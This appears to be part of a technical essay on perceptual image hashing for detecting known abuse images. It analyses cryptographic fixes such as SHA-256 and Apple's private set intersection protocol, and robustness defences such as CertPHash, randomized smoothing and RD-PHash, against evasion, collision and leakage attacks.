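Two pictures with the same NeuralHash still match after hashing with SHA-256, because SHA-256 always returns the same output for the same input. If their NeuralHashes differ by even one bit, the SHA-256 outputs are unrelated. For example, the toy hashes 1110 and 1100 agree in three of four positions, and 1110 and 0001 agree in none, but the SHA-256 values of either pair would agree in about half of their 256 bits.

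### The repeated experiments

When Bhatia and Meng repeated their experiments with the extra step, the blending curves stayed near 0.5 except at the ends, and category guesses were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

The search for near-collisions did much worse than before, although the similarity of its best results was still consistently above 0.5. Bhatia and Meng attribute the excess to luck, because the search keeps the best of many hashes. If they compared all 256 bits, the best of 1,100 random hashes would have a similarity of about 0.60 on average.

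These results follow almost directly from the design of SHA-256. An attack that compares similarity scores must fail when the scores become random, so the experiments confirm that the attacks relied on similarity. The experiments are a weaker test of the defence because they reused the earlier attacks unchanged. A real attacker would know about the SHA-256 step and look for a way around it.

Bhatia and Meng did not try to stop evasion, which they say "will clearly work just as well" as before. Evasion only requires changing the NeuralHash, and SHA-256 gives a different output when its input changes. The blended petrol pump image, whose NeuralHash no longer matched the original's, would therefore evade the SHA-256 version too.

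### No room for a near miss

According to Bhatia and Meng, the extra SHA-256 step preserves neighbourhood consistency because equal hashes stay equal. This is correct under their strict definition, but it ignores pictures whose hashes are close without being equal. A service comparing the original perceptual hashes could accept a difference of two or three bits, but after SHA-256 is applied, a hash that was off by one bit looks no different from the hash of an unrelated picture.

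The fix therefore limits a service to exact matching, which missed about two thirds of the near-identical faces in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test. Apple had planned to match exactly anyway, so the fix would not have made its system less able to find copies, but a service that uses PDQ or PhotoDNA would lose most of its ability to find altered ones.

A service could restore a little tolerance by listing every code within a few bits of a picture's 96-bit code and applying SHA-256 to each one. A tolerance of three bits requires 147,537 values per picture, which a phone could compute quickly, but ten bits requires about 13 trillion. The method is practical only for very small differences, and it would produce the same additional false matches as any other way of accepting them.

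### Testing candidates without a key

SHA-256 has no secret key, so anyone who can run NeuralHash can apply SHA-256 to the result and compare it with a stored value. If they match, the stored value almost certainly came from the same picture or a close copy. A blackmailer could therefore still find out whether a victim had reported an image.

Websites that store passwords have the same problem. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but an attacker can hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches. Someone could likewise hash 100 million photographs once, store the results in about 3.2 gigabytes, and check any number of leaked lists against them.

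Websites add a salt, a different random string for each password, before hashing it, so that an attacker can't use one table of hashes for all of them. Salting each entry on a list of images would have the same effect, but the scanner would then have to compute a separate SHA-256 value for every entry each time it checked a photograph. Salts also don't stop an attacker from testing one particular picture.

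The candidate image doesn't have to be an exact copy. If someone has re-saved it and two bits of its NeuralHash have changed, the attacker can try all 4,657 codes that differ from its hash by at most two bits. A service could use the same method to restore some tolerance to its scanner, but the attacker can get the same tolerance.

A service that collects unkeyed SHA-256 values can also link accounts that have the same picture, even without knowing what the picture shows, because the same NeuralHash always gives the same SHA-256 value.

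Even so, SHA-256 protects pictures that the attacker cannot guess. An attacker who has the raw NeuralHash of a private photograph could estimate its category from the hashes of other people's photographs. If the NeuralHash is hashed with SHA-256, the attacker would need a picture with nearly the same NeuralHash, and for most private photographs nobody else has one.

### Reading the code before SHA-256

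With client-side scanning, the device's owner can stop the computation just before SHA-256 and read the 96 bits, or stop it earlier and read the 128 features, so they can still get the nearly linear signal for any picture they hold.

This does not help with a target known only by its SHA-256 value. To score a mixture, Bhatia and Meng's search has to compare the mixture's 96 bits with the target's, which the attacker cannot recover from the SHA-256 value.

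However, someone who has the target picture can compute those bits, and the attacks then work as before. Images with identical NeuralHash values also have identical SHA-256 values. The people most likely to have a listed picture are those who trade in such material and those who maintain the list, so the fix protects least against them.

Hashing the hash also doesn't prevent the reversed attack that Prokos and colleagues described, in which someone gives an illegal picture the hash of a popular harmless one and gets it onto the list. That attacker needs only the harmless picture's hash, which anyone can compute. Accidental collisions also remain, since the 12 pairs of different-looking faces with equal NeuralHashes would have equal SHA-256 values too.

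A secret key would stop outsiders from testing candidates, but a device that computes keyed hashes in the ordinary way must contain the key, and its owner could extract it. A client-side scanner therefore needs a way for the device to use a key without having access to it.

### How Apple's protocol used a hidden key

Apple's private set intersection protocol hashed the perceptual hash a year before Bhatia and Meng proposed doing so, and it also used a secret key. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* identifies at least three sets of hash functions in the system. The first turns a picture into its NeuralHash. Another, called H, turns the NeuralHash into a point on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Bhowmick and colleagues treat H as a random oracle, so similar NeuralHashes go to unrelated points.

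The server chooses a secret number α. For each listed hash x, it computes the point

P = αH(x)

and sends these points to every device. It also sends L = αG, where G is a fixed public point. Under a standard assumption about elliptic curves, nobody can work out α from L and G or tell the points P from random ones, so the device's owner cannot test whether a candidate is on the list.

For a photograph with hash y, the device finds the place in the table where y would be if it were listed. It takes the point P stored there, chooses two random numbers β and γ, and computes

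Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.

The device encrypts its message with a key made from S and sends the encrypted message and Q to the server, which multiplies Q by α. If the photograph is on the list, P equals αH(y), so αQ equals S and the server can decrypt the message. Otherwise, αQ is an unrelated point and decryption fails.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with ordinary numbers, where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let G be 1 and α be 7, so L is 7. Suppose H turns a listed hash into 20. Its blinded version is 7 × 20 = 140, which leaves a remainder of 39. A device with the same picture chooses β = 3 and γ = 5. It computes Q = 3 × 20 + 5 × 1 = 65 and S = 3 × 39 + 5 × 7 = 152, which leaves a remainder of 51. The server computes 7 × 65 = 455, which also leaves 51, so it can open the message.

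If H had turned the photograph's hash into 21 instead, Q would have been 68 and S would still have been 51. The server would have computed 7 × 68 = 476, which leaves a remainder of 72, so it could not have decrypted the message. With ordinary numbers, anyone could work out from L that α is 7, but the elliptic curve makes that calculation infeasible.

### What each side learns

The device learns the length of the list and nothing else about it. Bhowmick and colleagues also require that the device not learn whether a photograph matched, because the device's owner could then add test pictures and watch whether the number of matches changed. The protocol prevents this form of the candidate test by never sending the device a result.

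The server learns nothing about photographs outside the list except their identifiers, which are random labels for stored files. For photographs on the list, a second layer of encryption protects the contents until there are enough matches. Each matching message contains a share of the key to this layer. The shares work like points on a line that hides a number as the height at which it crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Two points are enough to work out this height, but one point reveals nothing about it. Apple used a curve instead of a line, so that the number of points needed to determine it is one more than the threshold.

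Summaries of the protocol tend to overstate how much it hides below the threshold. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) says it reveals the intersection only when there are enough matches. IETF's slides *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end to end encrypted communications* list the size of the intersection as what the server learns below the threshold in the basic threshold version. By Bhowmick and colleagues' definition, the server also learns which identifiers matched. The synthetic matches hide this only partly, by mixing in identifiers that did not match.

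The mathematical guarantees have limits too. A dishonest server could fill the empty places in its table with additional hashes instead of random points, and no device could detect this. An outside party who knew the list could certify that the table was correct, but Apple chose to rely on measures outside the protocol instead. If α leaked, anyone with the table could compute αH(y) for a candidate y and look for it there, which would make the hidden list as easy to test as a list of SHA-256 values.

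The protocol requires modest computation. The work for each photograph does not depend on the length of the list, and the device sends one short message per photograph. The server may drop a small, random share of the listed hashes because they do not fit in its table, and it makes a new random selection at each update. A user can also defeat the system by withholding photographs from it, which Bhowmick and colleagues accept as unavoidable.

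Duplicate photographs can also inflate the match count. If someone copies a photograph from a USB drive to two devices, the copies can receive different identifiers and count as two matches. One accidental match could therefore count several times towards the threshold of 30. Bhowmick and colleagues say that another mechanism, which they do not describe, deals with this.

The largest drawback is that only equal hashes match. Hiding the list and the results does not make NeuralHash any better at recognising an altered copy.

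Hawkes and colleagues suggest private set intersection for services like Take It Down, with the roles changed. The person reporting an image would hold the short list, and the platforms would hold the hashes of everything on their servers. A platform would learn only which of its own pictures had been reported. It would not see the hashes of images it did not have, so it could not try to reconstruct those images. But basic set intersection finds only identical hashes, while services generally match PDQ hashes within a distance, so the protocol would miss more copies unless it also tolerated differences.

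### Matching nearby codes in private

*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) proposes protocols that can tolerate differences between hashes. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) called this general approach private hash matching. Some of the 2021 protocols are for services willing to disclose their list. Others can keep the list secret and do not reveal matches to users.

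*Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021) explains how the approximate version works with PDQ. The server divides its list into buckets. The user's device uses its picture's PDQ hash to choose a bucket, then fetches that bucket by private information retrieval, which gets an entry from a database without revealing which one. The two sides then run an encrypted computation that tests whether any hash in the bucket is close enough to the picture's.

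With buckets, the device does not have to compare its picture with the whole list, but it can miss matches. Suppose the choice of bucket depended on ten of PDQ's 256 bits, and an edit changed 5% of all bits. The chance that all ten bits stayed the same would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the altered copies would go to the wrong bucket, even though their hashes were well within the permitted distance. Kulshrestha and Mayer describe the added risk of misses in their protocols as limited. Choosing the buckets better or searching several of them reduces this risk, but searching several takes more work.

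With a list of about a million hashes, the protocol took 37.2 seconds to set up and 27.5 seconds for each picture. These times include both sides of the computation, run on the same workstation, but not network delays. Processing 100 pictures a day for one person would take about 46 minutes of computing. Processing the 4.5 billion pictures sent on WhatsApp each day in 2017 would require roughly 1.4 million such workstations running continuously.

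Kulshrestha and Mayer consider their constructions practical for mobile devices, while *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* calls the approximate protocol "still rather expensive". Both can be right, since a phone could check an occasional picture in the background, but a large messaging service could hardly check every picture this way. The timings are from 2021.

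Newer protocols for fuzzy private set intersection, which finds close matches as well as exact ones, are more efficient than earlier ones. Many first sort items into bins so that only likely pairs need a full comparison. In some, the amount of data exchanged depends on the permitted distance and not on the length of the hash, which helps most when that distance is small. The attack studies used PDQ thresholds as high as 90 bits out of 256, so the savings for perceptual hashes may be smaller than the general results suggest.

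*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) reviews other protocols that require users to trust either several parties not to collude or SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors. Colluding parties could read the user's query, and researchers have found attacks on SGX. The paper considers both assumptions unproven for end-to-end encrypted services.

According to the IETF slides, the server in Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol for private approximate matching learns whether a single hash is within the permitted distance of a listed one. Unlike Apple's protocol, it has no threshold of 30 matches, so each false match immediately reveals something about an innocent picture to the server. The lack of a threshold matters more here than it would with exact matching, because approximate matching produces more false matches.

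Hiding the result from the user also matters more when the rule is tolerant. A user who sees the result of an exact test learns only whether one code is listed. With a tolerant test, someone who found a match could change the picture a little at a time, note when it stopped matching, and narrow down the listed code.

### Hashes that preserve a distance test

Private matching needs two parties to exchange messages. A property-preserving hash is meant to allow the comparison from two short codes alone. It shortens strings x and y to h(x) and h(y), and an accompanying test uses these to determine whether x and y have a certain property, such as being within a given Hamming distance. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) began the study of versions that resist deliberately chosen inputs. Such a hash is robust if nobody with realistic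 computing power, even knowing h, can find two strings for which the test gives the wrong result.

Charikar's hyperplane bits lack this guarantee because his formula averages over random planes chosen independently of the vectors. An attacker who knows the planes can choose vectors whose bits give a misleading estimate of the angle between them.

Boyle and colleagues' constructions leave a gap around the threshold in which the test may return either answer. With a threshold of 100 bits and a gap of 10%, for example, the result is reliable only for distances of up to 90 or at least 110. Boyle and colleagues also proved that no hash that shortens its inputs can avoid a gap when the threshold is half the length of the strings.

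Fleischhacker and Simkin closed the gap for much smaller thresholds in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*. They first turn a bit string into a set of numbers. If the bit in position i is 1, the set contains 2i − 1, and if the bit is 0, it contains 2i. The toy hash 1110 becomes {1, 3, 5, 8}, and 1100 becomes {1, 3, 6, 8}. Each position where the strings differ gives each set one number that the other lacks.

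They then turn each set into a polynomial that is zero at exactly those numbers:

u(z) = (z − 1)(z − 3)(z − 5)(z − 8)

v(z) = (z − 1)(z − 3)(z − 6)(z − 8).

The shared factors in u(z)/v(z) cancel, leaving (z − 5)/(z − 6). When fewer bits differ, this fraction is simpler and takes fewer values to reconstruct. The hash therefore consists mainly of the polynomial's values at a few fixed points. At z = 9, for instance, u is 192 and v is 144, so their ratio is 4/3, which equals (9 − 5)/(9 − 6). If the strings are close enough, the ratios at the fixed points determine the whole fraction.

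If the strings are too far apart, the same calculation can produce a wrong fraction. To detect this, the test also checks the fraction at a secret point r, using an encrypted value included in each hash. An attacker who knew r could choose strings that are too far apart but still pass the check, so whoever sets up the function must not keep or reveal r. *Property Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance from Standard Assumptions* (2022) presents a later construction whose description does not depend on such a hidden structure.

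These hashes are a poor fit for NeuralHash because its codes are so short. Fleischhacker and Simkin's hash, which tests whether two strings differ in at least t bits, contains 2t + 1 numbers, each at least 128 bits long at the usual security level. Accepting up to ten differing bits requires t = 11, which makes the hash at least 2,944 bits long, about 31 times the length of the NeuralHash code it is meant to shorten. Even for PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit code, the hash is shorter than the code only if the test accepts no more than two differing bits.

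Property-preserving hashes also do not promise secrecy, because their definition requires correct results but does not require hiding the input. Anyone who can run the test can hash a candidate picture and compare it with a stored hash. Unlike a SHA-256 comparison, this test would also recognise a slightly altered copy. Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Hamming Distance Computation with Property-Preserving Hashing*, shows how to estimate the distance between two strings from such hashes, in the simplest version by a binary search over thresholds. Zhao presents this as a useful feature, but the attacks on NeuralHash relied on knowing the distance between codes to make progress.

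### Comparing the wrong codes correctly

The table compares the four approaches. Its last two columns show what happens to a listed picture after an edit changes one bit of its code, and to an innocent picture with the same code as a listed one.

| Approach | Hidden from the device's owner | Hidden from the service | Copy with one changed bit | Innocent picture with an equal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
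| SHA-256 after the hash | Listed codes, unless the owner has a similar picture | Codes of users' pictures, unless the service has a similar picture | Missed | Matches |
| Apple's protocol | The list and the results | Unlisted pictures, and the contents of matches up to the threshold | Missed | Matches |
| Private approximate matching | The results and, optionally, the list | Everything except whether each picture matches | Usually found | Matches |
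| Property-preserving hashes | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed | Found if the test allows it | Matches |

The last column is the same throughout because every approach takes the perceptual hash as its input. If two different pictures have the same code, no later calculation on that code can tell them apart. Bhowmick and colleagues require their protocol to have no false positives, meaning that a code outside the list must never count as a match. If an innocent photograph has a listed code, the protocol is still working correctly when it reports a match.

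Tolerating differences helps with small accidental changes, but not with a deliberate attack that moves a picture's code as far from the original as an unrelated picture's code would be. A property-preserving hash would correctly show that the two codes are far apart, because the error occurs earlier, when the network turns the picture into bits. The hash's guarantee covers attackers who choose the bit strings, but not errors that an attacker causes in the network by choosing the picture.

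*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* lists three known problems with perceptual hashes: people can invert them, generate collisions, and change them substantially with minimal edits to the image. Cryptography can do much to prevent inversion by hiding the codes, since an attacker needs a code to reconstruct a face from it. Hiding the target codes also makes some collisions harder to produce, but it doesn't prevent accidental collisions or stop small edits from changing the hash.

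Hiding the list also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could count collisions because they could compute and compare the hashes themselves. If the list is blinded and the results are secret, researchers and users cannot check how often innocent photographs match it and would have to rely on error rates published by the service or by an auditor with access to the list.

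## Making the hash and the matching rule more robust

Cryptography can hide a code but cannot correct it, so preventing evasion and collisions requires changing the function that computes the codes or the rule that compares them. Some of these defences come with a mathematical proof, although it may cover only very small changes to the input.

### Training a hash that comes with a proof

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate existing hashes such as PDQ and PhotoDNA. They then proved, picture by picture, that no change up to a set size could break a match. Unlike tests against particular attacks, these proofs cover every change within the limit, including those made by unknown attacks.

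The proof calculates a range for each value in the network instead of a single number. Suppose a brightness value is 0.5 and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A layer that doubles its input and subtracts 1 turns this into a range from −0.2 to 0.2, and a ReLU turns that into 0 to 0.2. The final layer gives a range for every number in the hash. If even the worst combination of values in these ranges stays within the matching threshold, no allowed change can break the match.

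These ranges are often wider than they need to be. If two units both output the same value x, between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this excess can grow until the ranges prove nothing. CertPHash therefore uses a tighter method as well, and trains the network to keep its ranges narrow. Training minimises the sum

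L = L_evasion + λL_collision + μL_func.

The first term is an upper limit on how far an allowed change could move the hash from its target. The second penalises the network if allowed changes could bring the hashes of two different training pictures within the matching threshold. The third keeps the ranges stable early in training. The constants λ and μ set the balance between the terms.

Yang and colleagues tested CertPHash on 10,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. When they trained the network for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every colour value, they could certify all 10,000 against evasion. With ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures, they could certify only 0.01%. Loose ranges explain part of the gap, but a real attack with changes slightly beyond the certified limit also evaded the adversarially trained network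 on 68.8% of pictures, compared with 1.0% for CertPHash.

The guarantee against collisions is much narrower. Yang and colleagues certified about 95% of pictures, but only for handwritten digits and a small network, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. The calculation also compared only pictures in the test set. On photographs, a gradient attack with larger changes produced collisions in 18.7% of attempts, only slightly below the 21.7% for adversarial training.

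CertPHash handled ordinary edits well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. This score is the probability that an altered copy is closer to its original than an unrelated picture is. It is a poor guide to false matches on a long list, where even 2% of 100,000 entries is 2,000 pictures. The photographs were also only 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than NeuralHash's usual input.

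Training on COCO took 5.9 hours on one GPU, about five times as long as ordinary training, and used a quarter more memory. Once trained, the network computes a hash as quickly as an ordinary network of the same size. But a service that adopted it would have to recompute its whole list of hashes from the original images, which many services do not have.

### When stability comes from identical codes

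A function that gave every picture the same code would resist evasion perfectly but would be useless for telling pictures apart. CertPHash's collision term is meant to prevent this, but it may not always succeed. When Sun and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures, allowing up to 20% of the bits to differ, CertPHash's imitation of PDQ matched every pair, and its imitation of PhotoDNA matched 5.9%.

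Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a likely reason in *RD-PHash*. They measured the entropy of each bit, which is 1 if the bit is 1 for half of all pictures and 0 if it never varies. PDQ's bits averaged 1.00, but the bits of CertPHash's imitation averaged 0.50 or 0.43, depending on how strongly the training had guarded against changes. If every bit had an entropy of 0.43, each would take the same value for about 91% of pictures, and the codes of two unrelated pictures would differ in only about 16% of their bits. Yang and colleagues had certified the PDQ version only on handwritten digits, so it may have been poorly suited to photographs.

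### Protecting an existing hash with noise

Sun and colleagues' own defence, DualShield, alters reference pictures before their owners publish them (hardening) and replaces the single comparison with a majority vote (smoothing). It leaves the hash function unchanged.

Hardening a picture means finding a small change that makes its later copies match more reliably without bringing unrelated pictures closer. The change may be up to 16 levels in each colour value. The owner publishes only the hardened version, so an attacker has to start from that version. When someone uploads a picture, the service adds random noise to both the upload and the reference, compares their hashes and repeats this many times with new noise. The upload matches if most of the noisy pairs do. An attack that relies on a narrow weakness in the hash may fail because the noise moves the picture slightly away from that weakness.

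The table gives the average share of successful evasion attempts over three attack sizes, with a tolerance of 20% of the bits.

| | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, eight hashes | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box, eight hashes | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| White-box, NeuralHash | 100% | 71.3% | 20.6% |
| Black-box, NeuralHash | 35.2% | 31.9% | 4.4% |

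The eight hashes include the imitation of PDQ that matched every unrelated pair. Without it, the white-box average under the full defence is 13.5%. The true figure could be higher still, because Sun and colleagues seem to have optimised each attack without noise and added noise only when testing it. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average over many noisy copies while designing the attack.

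### Deriving the certified radius

Smoothing also allows a robustness proof for hashes that have none of their own. Let p be the probability that a noisy pair matches, and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value. If an attacker changes the upload by a Euclidean distance r, the centre of the noise moves by r.

How much p can fall depends on which noisy pictures match. In the worst case, they are exactly those on one side of a plane at right angles to the attacker's change, so that the change moves the picture straight towards the plane. Only the noise in that direction then affects the result. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For the pair to match with probability p, the plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. After the attacker's change, the match probability is

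Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half, and the majority vote is still a match, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The service cannot calculate p exactly, so it estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, p_low. The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 and 5,000 noisy pairs, with 99.9% confidence. If all 5,000 pairs match, the lower bound on p is 0.99862, because for any smaller p the probability of that result, p⁵⁰⁰⁰, would be less than one in a thousand. Φ⁻¹(0.99862) is 2.993, so R is 0.1 × 2.993 = 0.2993.

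With 5,000 samples, no pair can have a radius above 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that under the full defence, and NeuralHash averaged 0.2987, so the radius of about 0.3 mostly reflects the chosen noise and sample size. A million samples would raise the maximum only to about 0.43. More noise would also raise it, but would make genuine copies harder to recognise.

### How small a change of 0.3 is

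Sun and colleagues measured both the certified radius and the attacks on 512 by 512 pixel pictures, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two can be compared directly. The table converts each total change into a typical change per colour value, in brightness levels out of 255. The evasion rates are white-box averages for the eight hashes under the full defence.

| Total change | Typical change per value | Multiple of the certified radius | Evasion rate |
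|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 levels | 1 | None possible, with 99.9% confidence per pair |
| 40 | 12 levels | 134 | 0.09% |
| 90 | 26 levels | 301 | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 levels | 601 | 30.8% |

A certified radius of 0.3 is too small to matter much in practice. Rounding colour values to whole levels, as ordinary image files do, typically changes a picture of this size by about 1.0. CertPHash's proof allows every value to change by 8 levels, though on a much smaller picture.

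The case for DualShield therefore depends on its results against actual attacks, which are better than the overall average suggests. For NeuralHash, even the smallest attacks reduced the attacked picture's SSIM with the hardened picture to 0.74, far below the 0.981 of Bhatia and Meng's blends. The largest attacks reduced it to 0.20. Most successful evasions used the largest attacks, which visibly ruined the picture.

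But hardening also damages pictures. The average SSIM between original and hardened pictures was 0.74 for NeuralHash and about 0.63 for ViT2Hash, although Sun and colleagues call the change imperceptible. They acknowledge visible differences in texture for some hashes and suggest weaker hardening where appearance matters, which gives less protection.

The defence also made some simple edits more effective at evading detection. Cropping a picture to 90% of its width and height never evaded undefended NeuralHash in the test, but it evaded the defended version 26.7% of the time. For SSCD, a neural network built to detect copies, the rate rose from 2.0% to 79.3%. The proof does not cover cropping or rotation, which change many pixel values at once, and an attacker can crop a picture without calculating gradients.

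### Pictures already in circulation

Hardening works only if attackers never get the original. That may be realistic for a photographer who hardens a picture before posting it, but not for known abuse images, because unhardened copies are already circulating and no service can replace them. If a service hardened only its reference copy, attackers could still start from the original, a case that Sun and colleagues did not test.

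A service could still use smoothing for existing pictures, but the results are much weaker. For NeuralHash with smoothing alone, white-box attacks evaded detection 43.7% of the time at the smallest size and 94.3% at the largest. The average certified radius fell to 0.17.

Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy pairs to reach a decision and another 5,000 to certify it. Hashing 5,100 noisy copies of each of the 4.5 billion pictures that WhatsApp users shared daily in 2017 would take about 23 trillion hash computations a day. At one millisecond each, that would keep about 266,000 processors running constantly. Skipping certification would reduce this to about 5,200 processors.

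These figures exclude the comparisons with the list. A service could run the vote only on likely matches found with the ordinary hash, but a successful evasion attack would make that first search miss the picture the vote was meant to catch.

The service also needs noisy versions of the reference image, which it cannot produce from a stored hash, so someone who lawfully holds the image would have to supply hashes of many noisy versions instead of a single hash. The vote also does not fit Apple's protocol, which tests whether two codes are equal and hides the result from the device.

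### Training on attacks

Adversarial training avoids this extra computation when the service runs, because the service still computes one hash per picture. *ARIA* (2022) used it to train networks that trace altered pictures to their originals. Under small attacks, the system found the right original for 85.1% of pictures, whereas an earlier system found none. Without an attack, the share also rose, from 80.1% to 91.6%. *ARIA* reports that training takes roughly twice as long.

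Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, likewise found that adversarial training could both improve a measure of visual similarity and make it harder to attack. The measure is based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The result is encouraging for hashes, but the study did not test one, because its measure compares feature vectors rather than bits.

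In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a 96-bit hash called DINOHash. It uses DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, to describe each image with 768 numbers, then reduces these to 96 uncorrelated ones. Each bit records whether one of the 96 numbers is positive. DINOHash withstood heavy cropping, compression and blurring better than NeuralHash. Singhi and colleagues claim that adversarial training makes both evasion and collisions extremely difficult, even for an attacker who has the full network.

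Sun and colleagues' results do not support such a broad claim. Their white-box attack evaded undefended DINOHash every time at all three sizes of change. These changes were larger than the ones of up to 8 levels that Singhi and colleagues have in mind, so DINOHash may still resist smaller ones. Black-box attacks evaded it 15.6% of the time, less than half the rate for NeuralHash, but the two networks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to adversarial training alone.

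The estimate of DINOHash's false-match rate is also uncertain. Singhi and colleagues found the rate too small to measure, so they calculated it by assuming that all 96 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. NeuralHash's early collisions among faces show how badly that assumption can fail. Removing correlations between features helps, but uncorrelated features can still depend on each other, especially within a narrow group of pictures such as portraits.

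### Making the weakest bits stronger

Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler change to pHash and PDQ that needs no training. Most of a picture's cosine coefficients are small, so a small change can push them across the threshold and flip their bits. Their method, RD-PHash, mixes the coefficients before turning them into bits, so that each bit depends on both large and small ones.

Suppose two coefficients are 10 and 1, and the threshold is 0. A change of just over 1 flips the second bit. RD-PHash might replace the coefficients with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which gives 7.8 and 6.4. Flipping a bit now takes a change of about 6.4. Mixing can also make a bit easier to flip, since 5 and 5 would become 7.1 and 0, but real pictures usually have a few large coefficients and many small ones, so mixing should usually help.

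In tests with a fixed limit on the size of the change, this mixing reduced the number of flipped bits by up to 71%, even when the attacker knew the weights. The bits of the PDQ version still had an average entropy of 1.00. However, the first flip now requires a larger change partly because mixing makes the weakest bits harder to flip and the strongest easier, so an attacker who manages a large enough change may flip many at once. The coefficients also remain weighted sums of pixels, so the hash still changes as predictably during a fade as it did before.

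### Longer codes, secrecy and query limits

Adding bits to a hash mainly reduces accidental collisions, and how much it helps depends on the matching rule. Suppose two portraits of different people have feature vectors 10 degrees apart. With 96 random planes, they have a 0.4% chance of sharing the same code. With 384 planes, the chance falls to about 3 in 10 billion. But the codes would still differ in only about 5.6% of their bits on average, so a rule that allowed up to 10% of bits to differ would usually match them at either length. Longer codes also make exact matching easier to evade and reveal more about the picture.

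Keeping the hash function secret is meant to stop white-box attacks. According to Madden and colleagues, Microsoft requires PhotoDNA's users to sign non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements did not prevent PhotoDNA's reconstruction, and client-side scanning gives the function to every user. A company could publish NeuralHash's network and keep only the matrix secret on a server, but an attacker could still use the network to turn an image's feature vector by ten degrees, which would almost certainly break an exact match wherever the matrix placed the planes.

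Limiting queries to a server can hinder black-box searches, as the much lower success rate against PDQ with fewer queries suggests. Limits don't help once an attacker has a copy of the hash function, and an attacker who crops an image or recompresses it heavily may not need any queries.

Madden and colleagues also propose flipping a random share of the bits in each hash, so that an attacker can't tell whether a small change helped. Flipping 10% reduced the best attack success rate in their test from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. It also made faces harder to reconstruct from the hashes. But it rules out exact matching and uses up part of any tolerance in the matching rule. If the flips change with every query, an attacker can hash the same picture five times and take the majority for each bit, which leaves less than 1% of the bits wrong.

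### Why a stable hash can still collide and leak

The table shows which attack each defence mainly addresses and its most important gap.

| Defence | Mainly addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CertPHash | Evasion by small changes | Collisions between photographs |
| Smoothing | Evasion by small changes | Larger white-box attacks |
| Hardening | Evasion of newly published pictures | Pictures already in circulation |
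| Adversarial training | Attacks like those used in training | Larger or unfamiliar attacks |
| RD-PHash | Cheap bit flips in pHash and PDQ | Leakage |
| Longer hashes | Accidental collisions | Evasion under exact matching, and leakage |
| Secret design | White-box attacks | Extraction and client-side scanning |
| Query limits | Black-box attacks on a server | Attacks on a private copy |
| Random bit flips | Black-box attacks and reconstruction | Averaging over repeated queries |

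Most of these defences concern small changes to a single picture, but collisions usually involve pictures that are far apart. A hash can be constant around each of two portraits and still give both the same code. The proof behind smoothing also applies to pairs that don't match, so a change of less than 0.3 cannot turn a certified non-match into a match. However, making one photograph match another normally takes a far larger change.

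Stability doesn't prevent leakage either. A hash that recorded only whether a picture showed a church or a dog would hardly change after small edits, but it would always reveal the category. Features that survive cropping and compression often do so because they describe the content. Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked hash of an AI-generated picture may let someone reconstruct part of the prompt, so they encrypt the hashes.

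Robust training could strengthen the behaviour that Bhatia and Meng exploited. It penalises sudden changes in the hash, so a robust hash may change more steadily during a fade than NeuralHash does. To prevent this, training would have to make the codes of dissimilar pictures look unrelated as well as keep those of near-copies close together. CertPHash's collision term only partly does this, because it stops penalising two codes once they are too far apart to match, even if the distance between them still reveals, for example, that both pictures show churches.
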